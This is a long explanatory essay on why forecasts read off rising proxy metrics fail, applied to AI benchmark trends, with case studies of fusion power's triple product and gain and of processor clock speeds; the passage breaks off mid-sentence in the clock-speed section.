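# When a rising proxy metric did not bring the promised technology, and how to read AI benchmark trends

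## How a forecast is read off a rising metric

People who want to know when a technology will arrive often track a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that they think shows how close a goal is. Chip makers followed clock speed, fusion researchers followed the triple product (a plasma's density times its temperature times the time it holds its heat), and people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) now watch scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. The goal, such as a working fusion power plant, is called the milestone, and the threshold is the value of the metric at which they expect the milestone. Trend extrapolation extends the metric's past growth to estimate when it will reach the threshold.

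In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that forecasting from a rising metric relies on observable data and has worked reasonably well in neighbouring fields. Their example is Moore's law, the repeated doubling of transistor counts on chips. They also warn that the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. In fusion power, processor clock speeds, machine translation, drug discovery and driverless cars, a metric climbed for years, but the forecast failed or ran late. Breaking the forecast into its parts helps show what went wrong in each case.

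### The sum

Suppose engineers are building a robot that sorts household waste. On a test belt it sorts 40 items an hour, and the rate has doubled every two years. The engineers believe that a recycling plant could do without human sorters once the robot manages 4,000 an hour, a hundredfold rise. Six doublings multiply the rate by 64 and seven by 128, so the answer lies in between, at about 6.6 doublings. At two years each, that makes 13 years. In general:

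years to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

Some errors in the inputs change the forecast much more than others. If the plant really needs 8,000 items an hour, the date slips by one doubling time, or two years. If it needs 40,000, the date slips by less than seven years. If the doubling time is three years instead of two, the date moves from 13 years away to 20. But if the robot levels off at 3,000 items an hour, it never reaches the required rate, and the calculation doesn't account for that possibility.

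AI forecasters do the same arithmetic. The AI Futures Project forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. In a 2026 update, the group's simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that uplift is 2 today and will be 20 at the milestone, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in the group's fuller model, adds only three or four months. The starting value matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible uplift today, and growing from there to 20 would take more than three and a half years.

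### Four assumptions

The forecast for the robot comes true only if the score keeps rising, it keeps measuring the goal, the threshold is set correctly, and reaching that threshold is enough to achieve the milestone. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the engineers could miss the date by decades.

Past data rarely settle whether a curve will keep rising, because an exponential curve and the lower part of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, look much alike until the bend. This is disputed for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that an S-shaped version of a growth model fits the time-horizon record more closely than an exponential version does. The S-shaped version also fits better than the exponential curve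 from METR, the organisation that devised the measure, but it has more parameters than METR's curve, so that comparison is loose. According to the paper, the future of the trend depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

A metric can also rise faster than its earlier trend suggested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which merges many test results into one scale of ability, reports that a forecast made with its method in September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, would have been slightly too low. The assumed shape of the curve can outweigh everything else in a model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examines an AI Futures Project model with 33 parameters, in which one parameter, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than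 exponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A score can rise exactly as forecast while becoming a worse measure of the goal. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people optimise for it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was writing about policy. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Goodhart and Campbell with noticing the problem independently. *New paper* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the wording that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

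That notice lists four mechanisms, which the sorting robot can illustrate. In the regressional kind, the engineers build twenty prototypes and keep the one with the best score, which reflects some luck as well as skill. In the extremal kind, the arm may start flinging items into the wrong bin at very high speeds, so a link between speed and useful sorting that held at 40 items an hour fails at 4,000. In the causal kind, somebody may pack the test belt more densely, which raises the count without improving the robot. In the adversarial kind, the only one that involves anything like cheating, a supplier who wants the contract may train the robot on the same bottles and cans used in the test.

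A reader can also confuse a score with the goal when nobody has optimised for the score. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a trend in which the difficulty of the tasks that AI completes doubles every seven months, then describes AI systems as "over three times more capable each year" and, within six years, over 1,000 times as capable as today. The multiplication is correct, since six years hold a little over ten doublings, but the trend data don't show that a system is twice as capable when it completes tasks that are twice as difficult. A translator who can handle a hundred-page contract has a real advantage over one who can manage only a single page, but few people would call that translator a hundred times better.

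Somebody has to choose the threshold, often on thin evidence. The Rosetta Stone paper extrapolates its scale of ability to about 4.4 units by October 2028, but warns that this naive forecast may be wrong. That would be a rise of 1.8 units in three years, twice the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't predict any event until someone says what an AI at 4.4 can do. The AI Futures Project had this problem with time horizons. It now gives more weight to coding uplift, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would.

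*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an older example. Earlier forecasters had asked when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky concluded from a review of that work that computers might already have passed this milestone, and that it had very limited relevance for forecasting what AI could do.

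The brain comparison also shows how a forecast goes wrong when the milestone needs something that the metric leaves out. A condition is necessary if the milestone cannot happen without it, and sufficient if meeting it guarantees the milestone. Fuel is necessary for a car journey but not sufficient. A forecaster who reads an arrival date off a metric treats the threshold as sufficient, though most of the evidence usually supports, at best, the claim that it is necessary. Anything else that the milestone requires and the metric does not measure is a gap. The recycling plant, for instance, needs a way to remove batteries before they catch fire and a buyer for the sorted plastic.

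If the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, and the trend holds, the plant can do without its sorters in 13 years at the earliest, and the gaps determine how much later it happens. If the threshold is not necessary, because households might start sorting their own waste, it could happen sooner. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones on similar gaps for AI. In his account, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence.

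### Three ways to miss

Failed forecasts of this sort have three different histories, but people tend to describe them all by saying that the metric went up and the technology never came.

In one case, the metric rises but the goal stalls. Drug discovery is the closest match. Screening speed was a misleading metric there, because chemists could screen compounds ever faster while new medicines grew more expensive to develop.

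In another, the metric itself stops. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. The record triple product in tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped machines that hold a plasma with magnets, climbed steeply until the 1990s and then barely moved for many years. Both cases belong at least partly here, which matters because critics of AI forecasts like to cite fusion as proof that a rising line means nothing. For much of the long wait the line was hardly rising. The mistake lay in extending it, and a forecaster who went on checking the data could have seen the departure years before the due date. (Fusion had gaps as well, and computers went on improving after clock speeds stuck, so neither case fits here completely.)

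In the remaining cases, the promised technology arrived late or through a different method. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, years after their developers first promised them. Machine translation became good enough for daily use through neural networks, after researchers had spent years raising scores with an older kind of system. Until a late technology arrives, it looks the same as one that has stalled, so a judgment that a forecast failed should state when it was made. Someone who decided in 2019 that driverless cars had failed, for example, would have drawn the wrong lesson.

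### What counts as transformative AI

An AI forecast depends as much on the choice of milestone as on the choice of curve. The broadest milestone in common use is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016, using the agricultural revolution as a second comparison, and added a more detailed test. An AI would pass if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that brings on such a transition. It would also pass if it could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would also qualify if it drove the change itself. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative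 AI"* that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

Forecasters can't extend a trend to a target like "comparable to the industrial revolution", so they substitute something they can measure. Some use economic growth. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set the threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* at growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) of at least three to five times its historical average. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, studied a much higher threshold, growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. In a short summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson notes that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every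 20 to 30 years, and that at 30% it would double every two or three.

Others ask when AI could replace remote workers. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, and finds that about 34% of job tasks in the United States qualify. Automating them doubles the American economy in its cautious scenario and increases output more than tenfold in its optimistic one. A tenfold rise over ten years is about 26% growth a year, so AI could take over all remote work and multiply American output by ten in a decade without the country's growth reaching the rate that Davidson set for the world.

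A third group uses the automation of AI research as its threshold, reasoning that AI that improves AI would bring the other thresholds closer. Definitions vary even within this group. METR puts the point at which AI does 99% of AI research and development at about 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two forecasters' medians, mid-2028 and mid-2030, for the narrower Automated Coder. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each word their thresholds for automated research differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold, which a new model crosses if it breaks the baseline trend in measured AI progress. This may work well as an alarm, but it cannot work as a target for extrapolation, because extending a trend does not show when the trend will break.

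The choice of question can move a forecast date by decades, even within a single survey. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers asked in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Such forecasts have since moved earlier, but the 69-year gap came from changing the question. Part of the gap may be an effect of wording, and part reflects a real difference between stages. The RAND review distinguishes between a capability existing somewhere, firms putting it to use, and society changing measurably as a result. Forecasters disagree about the last stage even when they accept the first. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with forecasts of world growth above 30% a year.

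We can check forecasts about the older technologies against what happened, which we cannot yet do for transformative AI. Each of these technologies challenges one of the four assumptions in particular.

| Case | Rising metric | Assumption it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fusion power | Triple product | The milestone needs nothing else (a power plant is more than a plasma) |
| Processor clock speeds | Clock cycles per second | The curve keeps rising |
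| Machine translation | BLEU, a score for word sequences shared with a human translation | The score keeps measuring the goal |
| Drug discovery | Speed of early laboratory steps | The milestone needs nothing else (later steps must keep pace) |
| Driverless cars | Test miles per human intervention | The threshold is in the right place |

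## Listing everything the milestone needs: fusion power

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the sun. The milestone here is a power plant that turns this energy into electricity it can sell. Physicists have worked towards one since the early 1950s, and for much of that time they have judged their machines by the triple product. The case for this metric is unusually strong, because a short calculation shows what value a plasma must reach to keep itself hot. But the calculation covers only the plasma, and a power plant needs much more.

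### The heat balance

In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out what a fusion reactor would need to be useful. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) retraces his argument and extends it to real machines, which leak heat.

The easiest fuel to burn is an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron, which carries 14.1 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which carries 3.5 MeV. The magnetic field holds the alpha particle in the plasma because it is electrically charged, while the uncharged neutron escapes. The alpha particle then gives up its energy to the plasma as heat. If this alpha heating replaces all the heat the plasma loses, a state called ignition, the operators can switch off the external heaters.

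Suppose each cubic metre of plasma contains n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. Then, per cubic metre:

alpha heating = ¼ n² R E

Here R is the reactivity, which measures how readily a pair of nuclei fuses at a given temperature, and E is the alpha particle's energy, 3.5 MeV.

Against this stand the losses. A plasma at temperature T holds 3nT of heat per cubic metre, counting both nuclei and electrons. If τ is the time in which that much heat would leak out (the energy confinement time), the leak is 3nT/τ. The electrons also radiate X-rays, at a rate of Cn²√T, where C is a constant. At ignition the two sides match:

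¼ n² R E = 3nT/τ + C n² √T

Dividing by n², solving for nτ and multiplying by T gives

nTτ = 3T² ÷ (¼ R E − C√T)

The left side is the triple product. The right side depends only on temperature and is lowest at about 14 keV, where it equals 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. (Physicists measure plasma temperature in thousands of electronvolts, or keV, and 1 keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius.) At 14 keV, a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which is about 250,000 times thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds. A lower target is for fusion power to equal the heating power the plasma absorbs. This requires a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰, about a sixth as much. Both figures assume a clean, uniform plasma. A real plasma has impurities and cooler edges, and usually needs a higher triple product.

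### Why temperature is different

The balance depends on density and confinement time only through their product, nτ, so a machine can make up for a low value of one with a high enough value of the other. In its best shot of 1997, the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, held about 3 × 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre and confined their heat for half a second. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California crushes a pellet of fuel with lasers. In a shot there in August 2021, the fuel was nearly 500 billion times denser than JET's plasma but stayed together for only 89 trillionths of a second.

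Temperature can't be traded off in this way, because it also sets the reactivity. Cold nuclei rarely overcome their mutual repulsion and fuse. Below about 4.3 keV, a plasma radiates more energy than its alpha particles supply, whatever its density, so no confinement time is long enough to ignite it. Between roughly 10 and 20 keV, the reactivity grows about as fast as T², which cancels the T² in the formula's numerator. The required triple product therefore hardly changes over this range, which is why a single number works as well as it does. By 26 keV, the required triple product has risen again, to about 4.2 × 10²¹.

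A large triple product can therefore come from a plasma at the wrong temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), an update to their survey, advises readers to look closely at the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

### The record

The Soviet tokamak T-3, whose results started a worldwide rush to build tokamaks, reached a triple product of 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1969. In the data that Wurzel and Hsu compiled, the tokamak record is 7.9 × 10²⁰, set by the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton. They date the shot to February 1995 in their table and to 1996 in their text.

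That is an almost 40,000-fold rise in 26 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. A forecaster who applied the doubling formula in February 1995 would have predicted that tokamaks would reach the ignition threshold in the spring of 1998, after 1.9 more doublings. By 2025, no tokamak had even beaten TFTR's record.

The later record also shows that the triple product tracks performance only loosely near the goal. The better measure there is scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or plasma. The figures below come from Wurzel and Hsu, except for JET's triple product, which is calculated from its three factors.

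| Shot | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Scientific gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFTR, 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| JET, 1997 | 28 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| MagLIF, 2018 | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | none given (no tritium in the fuel) |
| NIF, August 2017 | 4.5 | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.03 |
| NIF, August 2021 | 10.9 | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.69 |
| NIF, April 2025 | none given | none given | 4.13 |

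TFTR owed its record triple product to a very high temperature, well beyond the range in which extra heat helps. JET's triple product was about 40% lower, but its gain was four times as high. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, uses an electric current to crush a metal cylinder of magnetised fuel. On a chart of triple product against date, its best shot is at the line for a gain of 1. But that line assumes a plasma at about 20 keV, and MagLIF's plasma was at 2.6 keV, so it was far from a gain of 1.

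At NIF, the gain rose more than twentyfold between 2017 and 2021, while the triple product fell slightly. The difference was in temperature. NIF results use a different measure of time from tokamak results, so they are best compared with one another. Once the fuel ignites, the burn blows the pellet apart sooner. This shortens the confinement time, so the triple product falls in the shots with the highest gain. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop plotting it for NIF after August 2021. NIF's gain first passed 1 in December 2022, and anyone still tracking progress by the triple product would have seen no sign of this major result.

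### From scientific gain to electricity for sale

Scientific gain counts as input only the energy that reaches the plasma or the pellet, not the energy used to deliver it. Wall-plug gain divides the fusion energy by all the electricity drawn from the grid. Wurzel and Hsu regard a wall-plug gain of 1 as the field's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight.

In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), John Holdren, a physicist who worked on fusion for decades and later became President Obama's science adviser, compares fusion output with the electricity used by the whole facility. In 2023 JET produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds. Its heaters put 35 megawatts into the plasma, but the whole machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity. NIF's April 2025 shot released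 8.6 megajoules from about 2.1 megajoules of laser light. Holdren estimates that a generator could have turned this into at most 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed, which implies that the shot used roughly 400 megajoules.

| Measure | JET, 2023 | NIF, April 2025 | Rough need of a plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific gain | 0.33 | 4.13 | 20 (magnetic) or 100 (laser) |
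| Wall-plug gain | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Electricity generated | none | none | several times what the plant uses |

NIF's scientific gain was more than twelve times JET's, but the two machines had almost the same wall-plug gain, 400 to 500 times lower than a working plant needs.

This comparison is unfair to JET and NIF, since neither was designed to save electricity. JET had copper magnets, which waste a great deal of power, while newer tokamaks use superconducting ones. NIF's lasers turn only about half a percent of their electricity into light, and Wurzel and Hsu expect about 10% from the lasers in a plant. Better lasers would narrow the gap by a factor of about 20. The remaining factor of 24 would have to come from raising the pellet's scientific gain from 4 to 100.

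The plant's requirements follow from a second balance. Suppose a plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, feeds some of that back to its own heaters or lasers, and sells the rest. If Q is the scientific gain and η the share of the recycled electricity that reaches the plasma or pellet, then

electricity sold ÷ electricity fed back = 0.4 × η × (Q + 1) − 1

A plant with lasers that are 10% efficient has no electricity to sell until Q exceeds 24. With magnetic heating that is 70% efficient, the threshold falls to about 2.6. A plant that only covers its own electricity needs can't pay for itself, so Wurzel and Hsu suggest that Q times the efficiency η should be at least 10. The plant would then sell about three units of electricity for each unit it feeds back.

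By the same formula, a plant could have electricity left to sell even with a scientific gain below 1. A gain of 0.5 would be enough if the plant recovered 95% of its output as electricity and put 90% of the recycled part back into the plasma. Ordinary steam turbines are far less efficient than that, but some companies hope to collect the energy of charged particles directly.

Much public confusion comes from people using one word for different milestones. Livermore, the laboratory that runs NIF, announced ignition in 2022 under a definition the National Academies adopted in 1997, which requires fusion energy to exceed laser energy. Holdren's Belfer Center article describes breakeven as still unsolved after 70 years. Both statements are true, because Holdren counts the electricity.

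### What the triple product leaves out

A power station needs more than a high wall-plug gain. Holdren says NIF's staff are lucky to manage two shots a day. A laser plant would need about ten a second, more than 400,000 times as many. A pellet cost around $10,000 when he last checked. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the 5 megajoules of electricity from NIF's best shot would have sold for 14 cents. Tokamaks have a milder version of the problem. They have run at high fusion power for seconds, and a plant would have to run for most of the year.

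Neutrons carry 80% of the reaction's energy. They weaken the structures they strike and make most metals radioactive. Weston Stacey, a Georgia Tech fusion engineer who has defended the field against its critics, estimates in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (1999) that the innermost few centimetres of a stainless-steel wall would need replacing about once a year. By his estimate, parts more than half a metre from the plasma would last as long as the plant. Robots would have to do much of the work, and the plant would earn nothing during repairs. Better alloys would last longer, but engineers cannot fully test a wall against fusion neutrons until a machine can produce them in large numbers for long periods.

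Fuel is another gap. Deuterium comes from seawater, but tritium hardly exists in nature. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. To replace the tritium, the plant must capture that neutron in a lithium blanket. Some neutrons will miss the lithium, so the blanket must also contain a material that multiplies neutrons. Stacey conceded that making and recovering tritium continuously at high temperature needed substantially more research.

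The finished plant would also have to compete on price. Holdren argues that fuel is already a small part of the cost of nuclear fission, where most of the money goes on building and maintaining the plant, so the cheap fuel that fusion's advocates often cite would give it little advantage. Every study of fusion economics he took part in found that undercutting fission would be very difficult.

The triple product doesn't measure any of this, and fusion researchers never said that it did. Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics and social acceptance as equally important, but chart only the first. The National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion*, written when the programme had nearly shown that fusion was scientifically feasible, noted that its engineering, environmental effects and cost still had to be tested. A forecaster who extended the trend to predict a date for fusion power was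 ignoring requirements that experts had already listed.

The same exercise works for any rising metric. The reader lists everything the milestone requires, crosses out what the metric measures, and looks for separate evidence on each remaining item. It also helps to ask when work on each item can begin. Pellet makers can cut costs while physicists are still raising the gain, so making pellets cheaper need not delay the milestone. Wall testing has to wait for a strong source of fusion neutrons, so some of the years of testing come after the metric reaches its threshold.

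### The plan for the year 2000

Fusion's most famous missed date, 2000, depended on the government building a series of advanced test facilities on time. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the plan, published by the US Energy Research and Development Administration in 1976, under which a demonstration plant could put fusion electricity on the grid by that year. Congress wrote the goal into the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for $20 billion over 20 years, and President Carter signed it that October. But the energy crisis was ending, Ronald Reagan took office three months later, and the government never carried out the Act's provisions.

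American fusion funding rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977, according to the Institute for Progress' *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024). In 1990 it was $318 million, although prices had more than doubled since 1977. An expert panel advised the Department of Energy that year to aim for a demonstration plant in 2025, with a budget that would rise to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. It also ordered the department to shut down TFTR and to leave ITER, the international project to build a much larger tokamak.

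These budgets matter for interpreting the curve, because the triple product grew mainly with machine size. Physicists in the 1970s had no full theory of why tokamaks worked so well, so they relied on scaling laws, which were rules of thumb drawn from experiments. Under one such law, doubling a tokamak's radius might quadruple its confinement time. Governments started the three big tokamaks, TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60, during the energy crisis of the mid-1970s. Those machines produced the best results of the 1990s, so the record kept rising long after the spending behind it had stopped growing.

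A chart with years along the bottom hides this. The line looks as though it rises with time, when it really rises with each larger machine that somebody pays for. In 1995 a forecaster didn't need any plasma physics to see that the trend was in trouble. It was enough to ask which bigger tokamak was under construction, and the answer was none. (AI trends also depend on rising spending, so the question applies to them as well.)

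### Why the date slipped

Dean, who led the advocacy group Fusion Power Associates, blames a lack of funding. After TFTR, the United States never built another large machine on the path to a power plant. The 1990 panel had counted on a Compact Ignition Tokamak, and Dean believes magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built it.

This explains a lot. Tokamak progress stopped where construction stopped, and the 1976 plan had described what would happen without the facilities. The explanation fits less well outside the United States. Stacey wrote in 1999 that European and Japanese fusion budgets had been growing, yet neither had built a demonstration plant or a tokamak larger than JET. Both were relying on ITER for their next step, and the United States left the project in 1998, so this isn't a clean test of what steady funding would have done.

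Other critics thought the trouble lay in the reactor itself. Lawrence Lidsky, an MIT nuclear engineer who had worked on fusion for about 20 years, published "The Trouble with Fusion" in 1983. He accepted that physicists might well reach their scientific goal, but argued that neutrons would make any deuterium-tritium reactor large, complex, expensive and unreliable. Stacey quotes his conclusion: "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." Lidsky wanted research on fuels that release few or no neutrons.

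Robert Hirsch came to a similar view, although he had run the American fusion programme in the 1970s and planned TFTR. His article *Fusion Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, judges the tokamak by criteria that a panel of electric utility technologists drew up in 1994. The panel wanted fusion plants to cost less over their lives than proven competitors, to be simple to regulate and to win public acceptance. Hirsch thinks tokamaks fail on every count. Engineers at Livermore had calculated that the core of ITER, as then designed, would weigh over 60 times as much as the core of a fission reactor of similar power, and Hirsch uses weight as a rough guide to cost. Operators can also suddenly lose control of a tokamak's plasma, and its superconducting magnets store enough energy to do serious damage if they fail. Regulators would probably demand a huge containment building.

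Stacey answered each argument in turn. Lidsky had thought the plasma chamber must have a radius of about three metres, but by 1999 better confinement suggested that one metre might be enough. Stacey argued that a complex machine need not be unreliable, since an engineer shown the plans of a modern airliner 50 years earlier would also have called it unworkable. He wrote that fuels that release no neutrons react far more slowly and would send all their heat through the inner wall, worsening a problem Lidsky had raised. Hirsch and two colleagues had written in 1997 that a fusion core would cost 30 times as much as a fission core. Stacey replied that the core usually makes up less than 10% of the direct cost of a fission plant.

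That last point helps fusion less than it seems to. If the core is 10% of the cost and becomes 30 times as expensive, the whole plant costs nearly four times as much. Stacey's defence therefore has to rest on his doubts about the figure of 30 and on detailed design studies. Those studies projected that fusion electricity in the mid-21st century would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission plants, 25% more than coal power and twice as much as gas power. Stacey thought that carbon taxes, cheaper waste disposal and further progress might close the gap. Without them, fusion fails the utilities' first test on his own figures.

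The engineering critics therefore have a good explanation of why a working tokamak might not sell. They don't explain why the triple product stopped rising in the 1990s, because costly walls and radioactive steel don't affect a plasma's temperature or density. The budget cuts explain the stall much better. The two accounts overlap, since legislators are less willing to pay for a technology if respected engineers tell them that no one will buy it, and Stacey believed that many decision-makers had come to agree with the critics. But American policy changed before Lidsky's article, when the energy crisis ended.

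The 1976 plan's forecast depended on $20 billion in funding that never fully came. The forecast was therefore never tested, and it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to money. Some indirect evidence comes from the 1950s, when fusion researchers were too optimistic even though their funding was growing quickly. Early in that decade, the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer planned a series of machines that would lead to something close to a prototype reactor within about ten years. American funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but by the mid-1960s physicists still didn't know whether they could confine a plasma long enough for it to be useful.

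Projects that did get their money also ran late. The American defence budget paid for NIF, which Dean described in 2004 as aiming to ignite a pellet around 2010. Its gain passed 1 in 2022. ITER fell about a decade behind its original schedule despite funding from seven partners, and its dates have slipped further since. Full funding would very likely have produced a larger tokamak, and perhaps ignition, well before 2000. But a demonstration plant by 2000 also required the walls, the tritium cycle and the economics to work on the first or second attempt, and the record of the funded projects gives little reason to expect that.

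### The position in December 2026

No fusion plant sells electricity. ITER is under construction in France, and Wurzel and Hsu, using the schedule as of August 2025, put its full performance at 2039. Its designers expect a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹, more than nine times TFTR's record. They are aiming for a gain of 10, half of what a magnetic plant would probably need, and ITER will not generate electricity. SPARC, a smaller tokamak with stronger magnets, belongs to the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. It was projected for 2027, with an expected triple product of about 6 × 10²¹, and its original mission was a gain of 2. Both dates had slipped since 2022. If either machine performs as designed, the tokamak record will jump for the first time in three decades, because someone has finally funded the next machine.

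Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with a lower triple product than the tokamak has already reached, because they expect those designs to make cheaper and more acceptable plants, Wurzel and Hsu report. In effect, they have accepted a lower score on the metric for a better chance of closing the gaps. This makes their announcements hard to place on any single scale. In October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" when it heated a plasma past 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). Tokamaks had passed that temperature by 1976, and it is well below the 4.3 keV at which alpha heating can begin to exceed radiation losses.

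*Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the California company Fuse set another such record by producing 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, the most by any commercial fusion firm. Even if each neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction, the shot released less than 4 joules, about a two-millionth of NIF's best. The American nuclear weapons agency NNSA (2026) announced that a third company, Pacific Fusion, broke ground in August 2026 on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque.

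Informed people still disagree about how long the rest will take. The Institute for Progress thinks at least one of the dozens of private fusion companies will probably build a working reactor, and that the real difficulty will be competing on price with other low-carbon power. Holdren expects the problems after breakeven to be almost as hard as breakeven itself, and would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

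## Finding what keeps the curve rising: processor clock speeds

The tokamak record rose for as long as governments paid for bigger machines. Processor clock speeds depended on improvements inside the chip that few buyers thought about, and when those ran out, clock speeds nearly stopped rising within about two years. In 2002 Intel was talking about 10-gigahertz processors, but in 2004 it gave up on releasing a 4-gigahertz one. Computers kept getting faster, but by a different method and only for some kinds of work.

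### What gigahertz measured

An electrical signal called the clock keeps the parts of a processor in step. During one clock cycle, each part finishes a small piece of work, such as an addition, and passes on the result. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles a second. At 3.8 GHz, a cycle lasts about a quarter of a nanosecond, in which light travels about 8 centimetres.

The speed of a program also depends on how much the processor does in each cycle:

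instructions per second = cycles per second × instructions per cycle

Clock speed became the usual stand-in for computing speed because buyers could read it off the box, while the number of instructions per cycle varied from program to program. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), part of a joint industry plan by chip makers from five regions of the world, gives clock rate as its example of how speed improves. Intel also preferred clock speed to other measures. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004), the European Commission criticised government agencies for specifying only clock speed when they bought computers.

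By 2003, clock speed was already an unreliable proxy for performance. Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar compared two of the company's processors in *Getting Gigascale Chips*, published in ACM Queue. The Centrino, made for laptops, ran at 1.6 to 1.7 GHz and handled whole-number arithmetic about as fast as a Pentium 4 at 2.4 GHz. It used 22 watts, compared with 60 to 70 for the Pentium 4.

*Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) gives Intel's clock speeds as 0.1 GHz in 1991 and 2 GHz in 2001, a twentyfold rise in ten years, or a doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, clock speeds would have reached 40 GHz in 2011 and 800 GHz in 2021.

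### Where the doubling came from

Every two or three years, chip makers moved to a new manufacturing generation that shrank a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 times their previous size. Twice as many transistors then fitted into the same area, and clock speed roughly doubled. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition System Drivers* (2001) attributes a factor of about 1.4 in clock speed to smaller transistors, which switch faster, and another factor of about 1.4 to shorter pipeline stages.

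A pipeline works like an assembly line. Designers divide the handling of each instruction into stages, and a new instruction can enter as soon as the one ahead leaves the first stage. Since the clock can't tick faster than the slowest stage can finish, dividing the work into more, shorter stages allows a faster clock.

Engineers measure the length of a clock cycle in gate delays, where one gate delay is the time a simple logic circuit takes to switch. A cycle lasted 32 gate delays in the 180-nanometre generation (generations are named after the size of their smallest features) and 26 in the 130-nanometre generation. The roadmap estimated the practical minimum at about 14 to 16, because of the time a processor needs to fetch data from its nearest memory or to add two 64-bit numbers. If the number of gate delays falls by a factor of 1.4 per generation, it goes from 26 to 16 in less than one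 and a half generations.

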